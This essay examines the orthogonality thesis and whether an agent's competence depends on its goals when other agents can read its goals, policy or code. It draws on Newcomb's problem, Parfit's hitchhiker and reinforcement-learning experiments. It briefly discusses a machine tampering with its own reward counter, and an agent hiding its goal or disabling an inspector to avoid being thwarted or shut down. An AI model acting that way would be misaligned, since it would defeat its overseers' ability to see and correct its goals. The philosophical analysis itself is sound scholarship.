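# Does competence stay independent of goals when others can read an agent's goals or source code?

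## The claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is roughly the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary, highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone would not lead the machine to adopt a better goal, although many people expect that it would notice its goal was pointless and change it.

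Discussions of the thesis usually picture one agent in a world that responds to its actions. But other agents might read the machine's program, or learn its goals some other way, and use what they learn to decide whether to trade with it, trust it or switch it off. Two equally intelligent machines could then fare very differently because their goals differ. Whether this counts against the thesis depends on the version of the thesis and the definition of intelligence.

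### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's narrower one

The standard statement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with orthogonal axes, a point's position along one axis does not determine its position along the other. The claim is about which agents are possible. Bostrom did not argue that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated among the machines people actually build, and he added in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the same modest reading, that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or anything else in particular.

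Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include good sense about ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, but a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom's definition therefore excludes most of the things that might have pulled a clever mind towards particular ends.

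Bostrom's qualifier "more or less" covers some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He also allowed that an agent may have reason to change its goals if others can perceive them.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, went further and conceded that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent might want to be much less efficient, to impress people who would like it to be much less efficient, or to prove a mathematical statement whose content depends on how clever the agent is. Other goals are too complex to use. An agent that needs twenty years every time it checks what its goal is will not get much done. Armstrong set both kinds aside, and also dropped the idea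 of goals and intelligence "varying" over time. He then claimed only that, for more or less any final goal of manageable complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence, a highly intelligent agent with that goal can exist.

Armstrong's case rests partly on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal it is given, so the thesis looks clearly true at that level of abstraction. To extend the argument to agents that could exist in our universe, he imagined an AIXI-like being with some goal G and vast resources that tries to design a real-world machine to bring about G. The best machine it can design would be the kind of agent whose existence was in doubt, a highly intelligent one that pursues G. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that this designer would fail for some G, and that a rich and strongly motivated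 human society would also fail, even with a million years to try.

That is a lot to deny, at least for a goal like paperclips. But the argument has a weakness. Even the best possible machine for promoting G may not be good at it if the world is hostile enough to G. That machine also may not have G as its goal. If others treat agents according to their goals, a designer who cares only about promoting G might get better results from a machine with a different goal.

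### The payment test

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a different pair of versions. Arbital is a reference site about AI alignment, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was a leading contributor. The weak form is that if a goal is tractable, meaning that one could feasibly work out how to achieve it, then some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything. The goal can be written as a utility function U, a rule that scores outcomes. A policy is a full specification of what an agent would do in each situation. The only hard thinking the agent has to do is then to answer the question "Which policies lead to outcomes with a high U?"

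In the thought experiment used to argue for this claim, aliens credibly offer a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip anyone makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to respond. They would buy wire, build factories, and invest in metallurgy, because better metallurgy means more paperclips later, and they would still eat so that they could keep working. This planning consists of answering factual questions about how many paperclips each action would produce. A mind that wants the money can answer those questions, and it is hard to see why they would be harder for a mind that wants the paperclips and gets no money.

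Arbital's strong form of the claim can be tested by comparing an agent that wants U for its own sake with an equally skilled agent that is paid to bring about U. If the strong form is true, the agent that wants U can always do at least as well as the paid one.

Under this test, impossible goals do not count against the thesis. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd at once, even if paid to, so an agent that wanted this and failed would not show that wanting a goal reduces competence. The strong form would be false if an agent that wants U faced a difficulty that an agent paid to pursue U did not. For example, a machine might be able to keep valuing paperclips only if a defect stopped it from seeing how silly they are, and that defect might also make it a worse engineer. The paid agent would not need the defect. Or a machine that wants U might have special trouble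 ensuring that it, or the successors it builds, will keep wanting U. Arbital counts such difficulties as evidence against the thesis, so the thesis is not true by definition. Arbital does exclude goals that specify the agent's own reasons, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

Armstrong had used a rougher version of the same idea. In an earlier forum draft of his paper, *General purpose intelligence*, he observed that a gun to the head can get people to put great effort into almost any task without changing their intelligence. Employment has much the same effect. A program that contained both the gunman and the victim, or both the company and the employee, would be an agent that pursues whatever the gunman or company can measure.

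### Two meanings of "strong"

The same literature also uses "weak" and "strong" for two claims about the environment. In this sense, the weak thesis is that for almost any pairing of a goal with a level of intelligence, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. The strong thesis is that they are compatible in every environment. A single kind of environment in which agents above a certain intelligence would not keep a certain goal would refute the strong thesis but not the weak one, though it is disputed whether an environment rigged against that one goal should count.

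Neither strong thesis implies the other. Suppose an intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist in every environment but was always five percent less efficient than an agent hired to make paperclips. Arbital's strong form would be false, but the environmental thesis could still be true. Or suppose the two agents were equally efficient everywhere except in one unusual environment, where a powerful neighbour forces every intelligent machine to rewrite its goals. The environmental thesis would then be false, but the two would still be equally efficient wherever anyone is likely to compare them.

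We can separate three claims. The existence claim is that, for almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible in some environment. Both weak forms are versions of this claim, and so is Armstrong's restricted thesis, though Armstrong also wanted the environment to be our own universe. The every-environment claim is that, in any given environment, almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. Arbital's strong form is that agents pass the payment test.

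### Reasoning skill and competence

All of these versions use the word "intelligence", which covers two things that usually go together. One is reasoning skill, which is how well an agent predicts, plans and chooses means to its ends, regardless of the outcome. The other is competence, which is the agent's success in achieving its final goal in a given environment.

Suppose an engineer installs the same paperclip-maximising program in two identical factories, one in Leeds and one in Lyon. The owner in Leeds never looks inside the program, and it makes ten million paperclips in its first year. The owner in Lyon uses a tool to read the program's final goal, dislikes it, and cuts the power before the program makes any paperclips. The two copies have the same code and so the same reasoning skill, and the Lyon copy may even have foreseen what the owner would do. But if competence means success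 in achieving a goal, the Leeds copy is far more competent.

Suppose the Lyon factory also had a hireling, a program that plans just as well but wants money and makes paperclips to earn it. The owner reads its goal, sees nothing alarming, and lets it work. The payment test gives a clear result here, because the hireling makes ten million paperclips and the enthusiast makes none. If the problem had been a shortage of wire, both would have made none, and nobody would have blamed the goal. Whether the enthusiast is treated well is a separate question. The owner might have kept it running, well powered and free from interference, on a computer with no access to wire. Many people would call that decent treatment, but the enthusiast would still make no paperclips.

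By Bostrom's definition of intelligence, the Lyon copy is as intelligent as the Leeds copy. Armstrong counted an agent as intelligent if it can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, whatever goes on inside it, which is much closer to competence. One suspicious owner does little to reduce an agent's success across general situations. But if every owner had the Lyon tool, the program would be unintelligent by Armstrong's definition while remaining highly intelligent by Bostrom's, even though its code had not changed.

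Arbital's wording of the strong form also shifts from reasoning skill to competence. It begins with how well someone could "figure out" a way to a high U if aliens were paying, and ends with how good the other agent can be "at achieving" U. This shift is harmless as long as nobody can see what an agent wants. Bostrom came close to this point in a footnote on the value of information. He noted that the usual formal models, in which extra information can never make an agent worse off, assume among other things that agents are not transparent to one another.

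### Doubts that need no outside reader

A goal might also make an agent less competent even when nobody else can read it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised this possibility with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. Yudkowsky was 99 percent confident in the thesis. He took it to be true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 percent as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equal technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap in efficiency shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. By that standard, he thought 99 percent was "clearly crazy". He thought it was still far too high if the maximiser needed to be only half as efficient, though he would then call the thesis "very likely".

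Christiano sketched three ways in which equal efficiency could fail. First, a large mind may contain many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves. Keeping them in line with one overarching goal may take constant effort, which a system that simply wants more influence could avoid by letting them drift. Second, the most useful learning methods may naturally optimise sensory signals, so that directing them at something in the world, like paperclips, uses a fixed share of the agent's resources. Third, it may be impossible for an agent to contain large computations that are indifferent to its goal, in which case agents with complicated goals have slightly more work to do. The payment test assumes two agents of equal skill, whereas Christiano questioned whether agents with different goals need the same resources to reach that skill. He did not claim to know, and thought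 the more important point was that "we really don't know what's going on here".

Christiano also estimated how much a small gap would matter. Suppose two projects race, the more productive one takes everything, and productivity varies at random by about a factor of two, following a log-normal distribution. A project with a five percent handicap then wins about 48 percent of the time instead of 50. The handicap lowers the logarithm of its productivity by only about 0.05, while the random difference between the two projects' logarithms has a standard deviation of nearly 1. The handicap would matter more with more rivals, or in a longer race in which luck averages out. Christiano called the loss regrettable but far from catastrophic.

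*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns a similar worry into a prediction. The essay grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that it must keep translating "paperclip", a rough human category, into each new and deeper picture of physics, and that it will lose to rivals that want intelligence and power directly. The standard reply is that a paperclip maximiser can also pursue intelligence and power for as long as they serve paperclips. The essay answers that doing this once doesn't mean the machine can keep doing it under competition. This may be right, but the essay doesn't measure how much of a disadvantage the translation is, and in Christiano's race a disadvantage of a few percent matters very little. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects on biological grounds that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved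 intelligence has values built in. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values arise separately in animals, but the existence claim requires only one possible machine in which they are separate.

Goals that refer to the agent itself raise a more logical problem. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) probes the thesis from four directions, one of which is self-referential contradictions, and Armstrong's exclusions are meant to deal with the obvious cases. The exclusions might have to be wider than they look, because a machine that acts on the physical world is part of that world, so any accurate model it has of the world includes the machine. If its goal is really "make my paperclip counter show a high number", a clever enough version will tamper with the counter. A machine that wants actual paperclips has a reason to leave its counter and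 its model of the world intact, since it expects that a corrupted model would lead to fewer paperclips. Leaving its own machinery alone is a means to making paperclips, so its final goal doesn't need an extra clause requiring this. The objection therefore rules out some goals, but not the goal of making paperclips.

### Some game theory

When agents respond to one another, the natural tool is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number, called its utility. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds these up, and picks the action with the highest total. Utility does not have to be selfish. For a paperclip maximiser, it could be the number of paperclips.

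The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells, and a prosecutor invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is called cooperating (with the other prisoner) and confessing is called defecting. With the conventional payoffs, and Tanya's number first in each pair, the game looks like this:

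| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tanya defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her whatever he does, which means that it strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Cinque, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

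Better reasoning does not solve this problem for the players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs, and that it works for any goals, selfish or not. For example, one player could be a paperclip maximiser and the other a staple maximiser, with payoffs in millions of paperclips and millions of staples. However intelligent they are, if they choose once, separately, and neither can inspect the other, each ends up with one million instead of the three million it could have had.

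The last term needed is the minimax value, which measures how badly a player can fare when the other is out to do harm. The lecture slides UBC's *Minmax and Maxmin* (2007) define it in two steps. The punisher picks the strategy that makes the victim's best possible reply as bad as it can be, and the minimax value is what the victim gets from that best reply. In symbols, for player 1 facing player 2, it is

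min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the players' strategies and u₁ is player 1's utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Cinque wants to hurt Tanya and cooperates with probability q. Her best reply is to defect, which gives her 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Cinque makes this as small as possible by setting q to zero, so Tanya's minimax value is 1. He cannot push her below that as long as she replies well, however much he dislikes her or her goals. The floor depends on the moves available, though. Give Cinque a button that leaves Tanya with −10 whatever she does, and her minimax value is −10.

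## What an environment can respond to: actions, policies, code and goals

If Cinque could read Tanya's plans, mind or wishes before choosing his move in the prisoner's dilemma, two versions of Tanya who made the same move could get different payoffs.

An agent's environment includes other agents and everything else that affects its results. Environments differ in which facts about the agent can change the outcome.

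### Four kinds of environment

In an action-based environment, the outcome depends only on chance and on what the agent does. A vending machine, for example, gives the same snack to any two customers who press the same button, whatever they are thinking. Textbook reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, normally assumes this kind of environment.

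A policy-reading environment can also respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) describes two agents that behave identically in every action-based environment. One always takes action *a*. The other also takes *a* on every turn, but it would take *b* on its second turn if its first action had been *b*, which never happens. A policy-reading environment can tell them apart. It simulates the agent, gives the simulation a false history in which its first action was *b*, and gives the real agent one point if the simulation then takes *a*. Only the agent that always takes *a* gets the point.

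An environment that reads an agent's code can treat two programs differently even if they would do the same thing in every situation. In another example from Alexander and colleagues, the environment looks up the agent's learning rate, a setting that controls how much each new experience changes its behaviour, and runs a copy of the agent with half that rate. The agent gains a point if it does what the copy would do and loses a point otherwise. This rule can separate two programs, P and Q, that both have a learning rate of 0.1. P always outputs a, while Q outputs a if its learning rate is 0.1 and b otherwise. They have the same policy, which is to output a whatever happens. But the copy of Q has a learning rate of 0.05 and outputs b, so Q loses a point on every turn while P gains one.

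A goal-reading environment can respond to the agent's final goal itself. Suppose two factories run identical programs that work towards whatever a separate file describes. One file describes paperclips and the other describes staples. Knowing each factory's goal gives an observer a basis for treating the two differently, which reading the program alone does not.

Each kind of environment can imitate the one before it. A policy-reader can ignore everything about a policy except what the agent actually does. A code-reader can run the program in any situation and see how it responds. A goal-reader that can also see the code can ignore the goal. The pairs of agents above show that the imitation doesn't work in the other direction.

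The distinction between code and goals is less sharp than the others. If we count each factory's file as part of its code, the two factories have different code, and a code-reader can tell them apart. In general, where a program's goal is written legibly in its code, reading the goal is one way of reading the code. But the goal need not be written there. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define an optimal agent as the starting program that scores best by some utility function, and they point out that this function need not appear anywhere in the program. The same program might even be optimal for two different utility functions.

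*Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* sorts theories of rational choice along similar lines, and raises a reasonable doubt about the middle of the list: why would an environment be able to see an agent's policy but not its program? One answer is that people often know an agent by its record. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers know that a type of car rarely takes risks, they may cut it off more often, which makes its journeys longer. They can know this without ever seeing the car's code. Conversely, someone who has the code may not know the policy exactly but, as Bell and colleagues note, can run the program many times to estimate how often it takes each action.

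### Newcomb's problem

The most famous policy-reading environment is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if she expected the agent to two-box. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in box B.

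Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version in which the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. If she is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, their average winnings are:

- One-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

With these prizes, one-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

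An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Learning that it had one-boxed would be very good news, because box B would then be 99 percent likely to contain the million. So the agent takes one box.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. Box B is already either full or empty. Two-boxing gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Two-boxing strictly dominates one-boxing, as defecting dominated cooperating for Tanya, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

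Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still split in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0 percent chose two boxes and 31.2 percent chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

The causal agent forecasts well enough to work out that the predictor has probably foreseen its choice, that box B is almost certainly empty, and that one-boxers get ninety times as much on average. It takes both boxes anyway, because leaving box A behind at this point would only cost it another $1,000. It would bind itself to one-boxing if it could do so before the predictor made her forecast, since the commitment would then cause her to fill box B. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, which has led to a long dispute over which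 problems are fair, but both sides agree that one-boxers get more on average. In the terms used earlier, two agents with the same goal and equal skill at prediction can differ greatly in competence because they use different rules for choosing.

Evidential decision theory also has trouble with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Someone who enjoys smoking can't affect whether they have the lesion, so they might as well smoke. Under the standard evidential theory, they should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Some refined versions get this case right, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that those versions also two-box in Newcomb's problem.

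Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule that would recommend both one-boxing and smoking. Their functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and selects the output that would lead to the best results. The predictor made her forecast using an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, so her model and the agent are like two calculators that show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. The agent therefore considers only two possibilities. Either it one-boxes and box B is 99 percent likely to be full, or it two-boxes and box B is 99 percent likely to be empty. It prefers the first, so it one-boxes. It also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and its presence doesn't depend on what the agent decides.

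The theory requires reasoning about something logically impossible, because it asks what would follow if a function had a different output for a given input, when it can have only one. People seem to do this informally when they think about how others will predict them, but nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

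### Parfit's hitchhiker

An ordinary judge of character can pose much the same problem as Newcomb's predictor. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and offers her a large reward to take him home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive, and he can't lie convincingly.

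In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, the driver wants $1,000 and the traveller values his life at $1,000,000. The driver can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy but cannot make the traveller pay once they reach the city. A causal agent in the city sees nothing more to gain by paying, so it refuses. An evidential agent also refuses, because it already knows it is safe and learning that it had paid would tell it only that it was $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. A functional agent would pay, so it usually gets the lift.

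If the driver judges both honest and dishonest travellers correctly 99% of the time, a traveller who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990, on average. A traveller who would refuse loses 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that even a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces might be enough to favour the traveller who would pay, since most people value a significant improvement in their chance of survival at more than $1,000.

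The traveller dies before reaching the city because of the refusal he would make there, so he hardly ever gets to make it. In an action-based environment, a choice he never faced could not have hurt him.

### A predictor that reads goals

What the agent wants the money for doesn't matter in either story. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a philanthropist both face Newcomb's predictor, and both one-box. The maximiser will spend its winnings on wire and the philanthropist will buy malaria nets, but both win $990,000 on average. If both two-box, they average $11,000 each. The driver in the desert would also treat them alike, as long as both would pay.

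A policy-reading environment can still be inconvenient for an agent with a particular goal. Imagine a predictor who fills box B only if she expects the agent never to spend the money on paperclips. The philanthropist loses nothing by meeting this condition, but the paperclip maximiser has to choose between a million dollars it can't spend on paperclips and a thousand it can. A hireling who makes paperclips for wages would face the same choice, though. The maximiser could follow any policy the hireling follows and make just as many paperclips, so an environment that responds only to policies can't make the maximiser fail the payment test.

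An agent can even make some policy changes without giving anything up. The agent in the earlier example, which would take b on its second turn if it had opened with b, could gain its missing point by changing its response to a situation it will never be in.

Now suppose the predictor ignores policies and looks only at final goals. She fills box B if the agent's final goal is human welfare and leaves it empty otherwise, and she identifies goals correctly 99 percent of the time. The average winnings under the two predictors are:

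| | Newcomb's predictor | Goal-reading predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Philanthropist takes one box** | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| **Philanthropist takes both** | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| **Paperclip maximiser takes one box** | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| **Paperclip maximiser takes both** | $11,000 | $11,000 |

With the goal-reading predictor, the agent's goal fixes the chance that box B is full. Its policy affects only whether it also gets the $1,000 in box A. All three decision theories now recommend two-boxing to any agent that knows its own goal, and the paperclip maximiser can expect at most $11,000. Even if it vowed to one-box or committed itself to giving all the money to charity, its chance of finding the million would still be one percent. If it had known about the predictor long enough in advance, it might have rewritten its own goal, but the agent collecting the money would then no longer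 be a paperclip maximiser.

Someone who wanted paperclips would therefore do better to hire the philanthropist, with a contract to buy wire with whatever money it found. The philanthropist would have $991,000 to spend on average, about ninety times as much as the maximiser. The maximiser fails the payment test in this environment.

An environment that can read an agent's code can be rigged against that one program. Orseau and Ring observe that when the environment contains the agent's code, for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of zero and every other agent a reward of one. But this is easier to escape than a predictor who reads goals. If a predictor refuses to pay one paperclip-maximising program, a programmer could write another that has the same goal and plans just as well, and the predictor would pay that one. Rewriting the program doesn't help against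 the goal-reading predictor, because she treats every paperclip maximiser the same.

An agent trying to respond to policies may in practice respond to goals, because a goal is often a clue to a policy. The driver in the desert may be unable to tell directly whether a traveller will keep his promise to pay, so she might judge by what he seems to care about. If she leaves behind everyone who cares only about money, some travellers who would have paid will die because of their goals, even though she was trying to predict their behaviour.

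### Learning agents in environments that simulate them

Newcomb's problem also causes trouble for programs that learn by trial and error. Bell and colleagues wrote a small version of it as a rule for giving rewards. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy one-boxes. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 10p on average. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5, so it is worth 5 + 10p. Whatever p is, two-boxing is worth 5 more. But the average reward for the policy as a whole is

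p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is only 5 for an agent that always two-boxes and 10 for an agent that always one-boxes.

Many learning algorithms estimate the reward from each action and gradually favour the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner keeps exploring, forms accurate estimates and settles on a policy, then every action it still takes must be the best one available given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is to two-box every time, so a learner that settles on a policy will get a reward of only 5. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies directly instead of learning a value for each action.

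Alexander and colleagues gave a more general definition. In the usual formalism, an environment is a function μ that takes the history so far and returns the agent's next observation and reward. The history is a sequence x₁y₁…xₙyₙ, in which each x is an observation with a reward and each y is an action. An extended environment also takes the agent π as an input, so its response is μ(π, x₁y₁…xₙyₙ). It can run π on any history, including an impossible one, before responding. Bell and colleagues' environments are narrower because they can use only what the agent would do if its latest observation had been different.

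The definition treats an agent as a function from histories to actions, so an extended environment can read the agent's policy but not its code. Strictly speaking, the learning-rate example falls outside this definition, because its environment needs the agent's program. The formalism also has no separate final goal for the environment to read, because the environment supplies the rewards and every agent is scored on how much reward it collects.

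One of their examples, Tempting Button, puts the agent in a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. If there is a button, the agent gets 1 point for pressing it and loses 1 point for not pressing it. If there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead simulates what the agent would have done with a button, then takes away 1 point if it would have pressed it and gives 1 point if it wouldn't have. Pressing a real button never has any bad effect, then or later, but an agent that always presses averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per turn, compared with +0.5 for one that never presses.

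Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps, repeating the test with five random seeds. Q-learning averaged −0.449 points per turn, DQN −0.467 and A2C −0.498, all close to the score for always pressing. PPO did best with −0.242, roughly what an agent would get by pressing three buttons out of four. All four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin in front of every button, which would average zero. The algorithms correctly learned that pressing buttons earns points. But in the rooms without buttons, nothing they did affected their reward, so they could not discover by experiment that their tendency to press was losing them points.

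This affects how one might measure intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed scoring an agent by its total reward in every suitable computable environment, with more weight on simpler environments. This is a measure of competence across environments in general, much like Armstrong's definition of intelligence. Alexander and colleagues kept the formula,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

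where V is the agent's total reward in environment μ and K is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, but they added up the scores over extended environments. Under Legg and Hutter's original measure, two agents that differ only in situations they will never reach must be equally intelligent. Under the extended measure, one can score higher than the other.

Alexander and colleagues also found a way to improve an agent's results by changing only what it would do in impossible situations. With their "reality check", the modified agent first checks whether it would have taken the actions recorded in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it freezes, repeating its first action forever. It never freezes in reality, because its real history always contains its own actions, and in any action-based environment it behaves exactly like the original.

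They tested the reality check on DQN and PPO with CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One test combined CartPole with an environment that penalises the agent whenever it acts differently from how it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. Another combined CartPole with the learning-rate environment. Over 10,000 episodes, repeated ten times, the reality check significantly improved the performance of both algorithms in both tests.

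Freezing probably helps because it makes the simulated copy easy to predict. Sooner or later, the copy with no rewards finds an action in its history that it wouldn't have taken. It then freezes and repeats its first action. After that, the real agent can avoid the penalty by always choosing that action, which is easy to learn. Freezing wouldn't help in every environment. The original agent would do better in one that simulated the agent in an impossible situation and penalised it for freezing, although Alexander and colleagues thought that such an environment would be contrived.

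## Problems rigged against one goal, and whether they count

A short argument against the orthogonality thesis can start from a predictor that pays philanthropists but not paperclip maximisers. Let U be a goal, such as making paperclips.

1. There could be an environment that inspects agents' final goals and ruins U for any agent that wants U.
2. In that environment, an agent that wants U achieves less U than an equally skilled agent that doesn't.
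3. Competence is success in achieving one's final goal.
4. So an agent's competence depends on its final goal.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so its opponents may also argue from possible environments, even contrived ones that exist only to make the agent fail.

### Testing the premises

The first premise requires a goal that an inspector can read, such as one a machine stores in a separate file. The inspector must also be able to affect U. It can thwart an agent that wants paperclips by melting them, but it can do little about a goal that concerns only distant galaxies, and it can't frustrate an agent whose only goal is to be frustrated.

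Anyone who accepts the existence claim has an extra reason to accept this premise, because the inspector could itself be an agent with a strange goal. Armstrong argued that machines could have a huge range of goals, and one of his examples was an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart some other agent. He remarked that vengeful people already behave like this. An inspector that thwarts every agent that values paperclips is much like an anti-agent. If almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence, this one probably can too, so some possible environments are hostile to paperclip maximisers.

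The second premise holds only if the enthusiast can't hide its goal or disable the inspector. The inspector must also count paperclips that the enthusiast gets others to make as the enthusiast's own. Otherwise, the enthusiast could keep its paperclips by paying someone who doesn't care about them to run the machines. This rule doesn't affect ordinary customers, because they want paperclips only to hold paper together.

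The third premise is a definition of competence, and the argument doesn't apply to reasoning skill. The enthusiast can predict exactly what the inspector will do and correctly conclude that no plan will save its paperclips.

The second and third premises also use different standards, since the second compares agents by how much U they achieve and the third judges each agent by its own goal. A machine that loves painting might leave more paperclips behind than the enthusiast, but that wouldn't make it more competent, because it doesn't want paperclips. The comparison works better with a hireling who earns a fixed wage for each paperclip that survives, because more paperclips then mean more success for both agents.

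### What the argument refutes

With these repairs, the argument shows that an agent that wants U can fail the payment test, because the hireling's paperclips survive and the enthusiast's don't.

Some people expect a paperclip maximiser to be at a disadvantage. Arbital's standard answer is that they must have a better policy for making paperclips in mind, and that a sufficiently capable maximiser would think of that policy too and adopt it. This answer fails against the inspector, because the enthusiast will lose everything even if it knows the hireling's policy and copies it exactly.

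A defender of Arbital's strong form could try to exclude the case of the inspector, who lets paperclips survive only if their maker had some reason for making them other than valuing paperclips. Arbital already excludes the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing them. The inspector imposes the same condition, but as part of the agent's environment instead of its goal. Excluding both would be consistent, but the strong form would then apply only where nobody responds to an agent's motives, which is a much narrower claim.

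The every-environment claim is about "almost any" goal, so an inspector that objects only to paperclips doesn't refute it. But an inspector that ruins whatever an agent wants, unless the agent wants staples, would make almost every goal lead to failure. The claim is then false if intelligence means competence. If intelligence means reasoning skill, refuting the claim would require an inspector that also deleted or damaged the agents themselves.

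Neither inspector refutes the existence claim. An enthusiast whose paperclips have been melted is still a highly skilled planner that wants paperclips, and the same program would make plenty of them in another environment.

### The mirror-image inspector

For every inspector that punishes a goal, we can imagine another that punishes its absence. Suppose an enthusiast and a hireling make 100 paperclips each. The first inspector destroys the paperclips if their maker wants paperclips for their own sake. The mirror-image inspector destroys them if their maker doesn't. The number that survive is:

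| | First inspector | Mirror-image inspector | Average if equally likely | Average if the first is nine times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enthusiast** | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| **Hireling** | 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

If p is the probability of meeting the first inspector, the enthusiast keeps 100(1 − p) paperclips on average and the hireling keeps 100p. The hireling's lead is 100(2p − 1), which is zero only when the two inspectors are equally likely.

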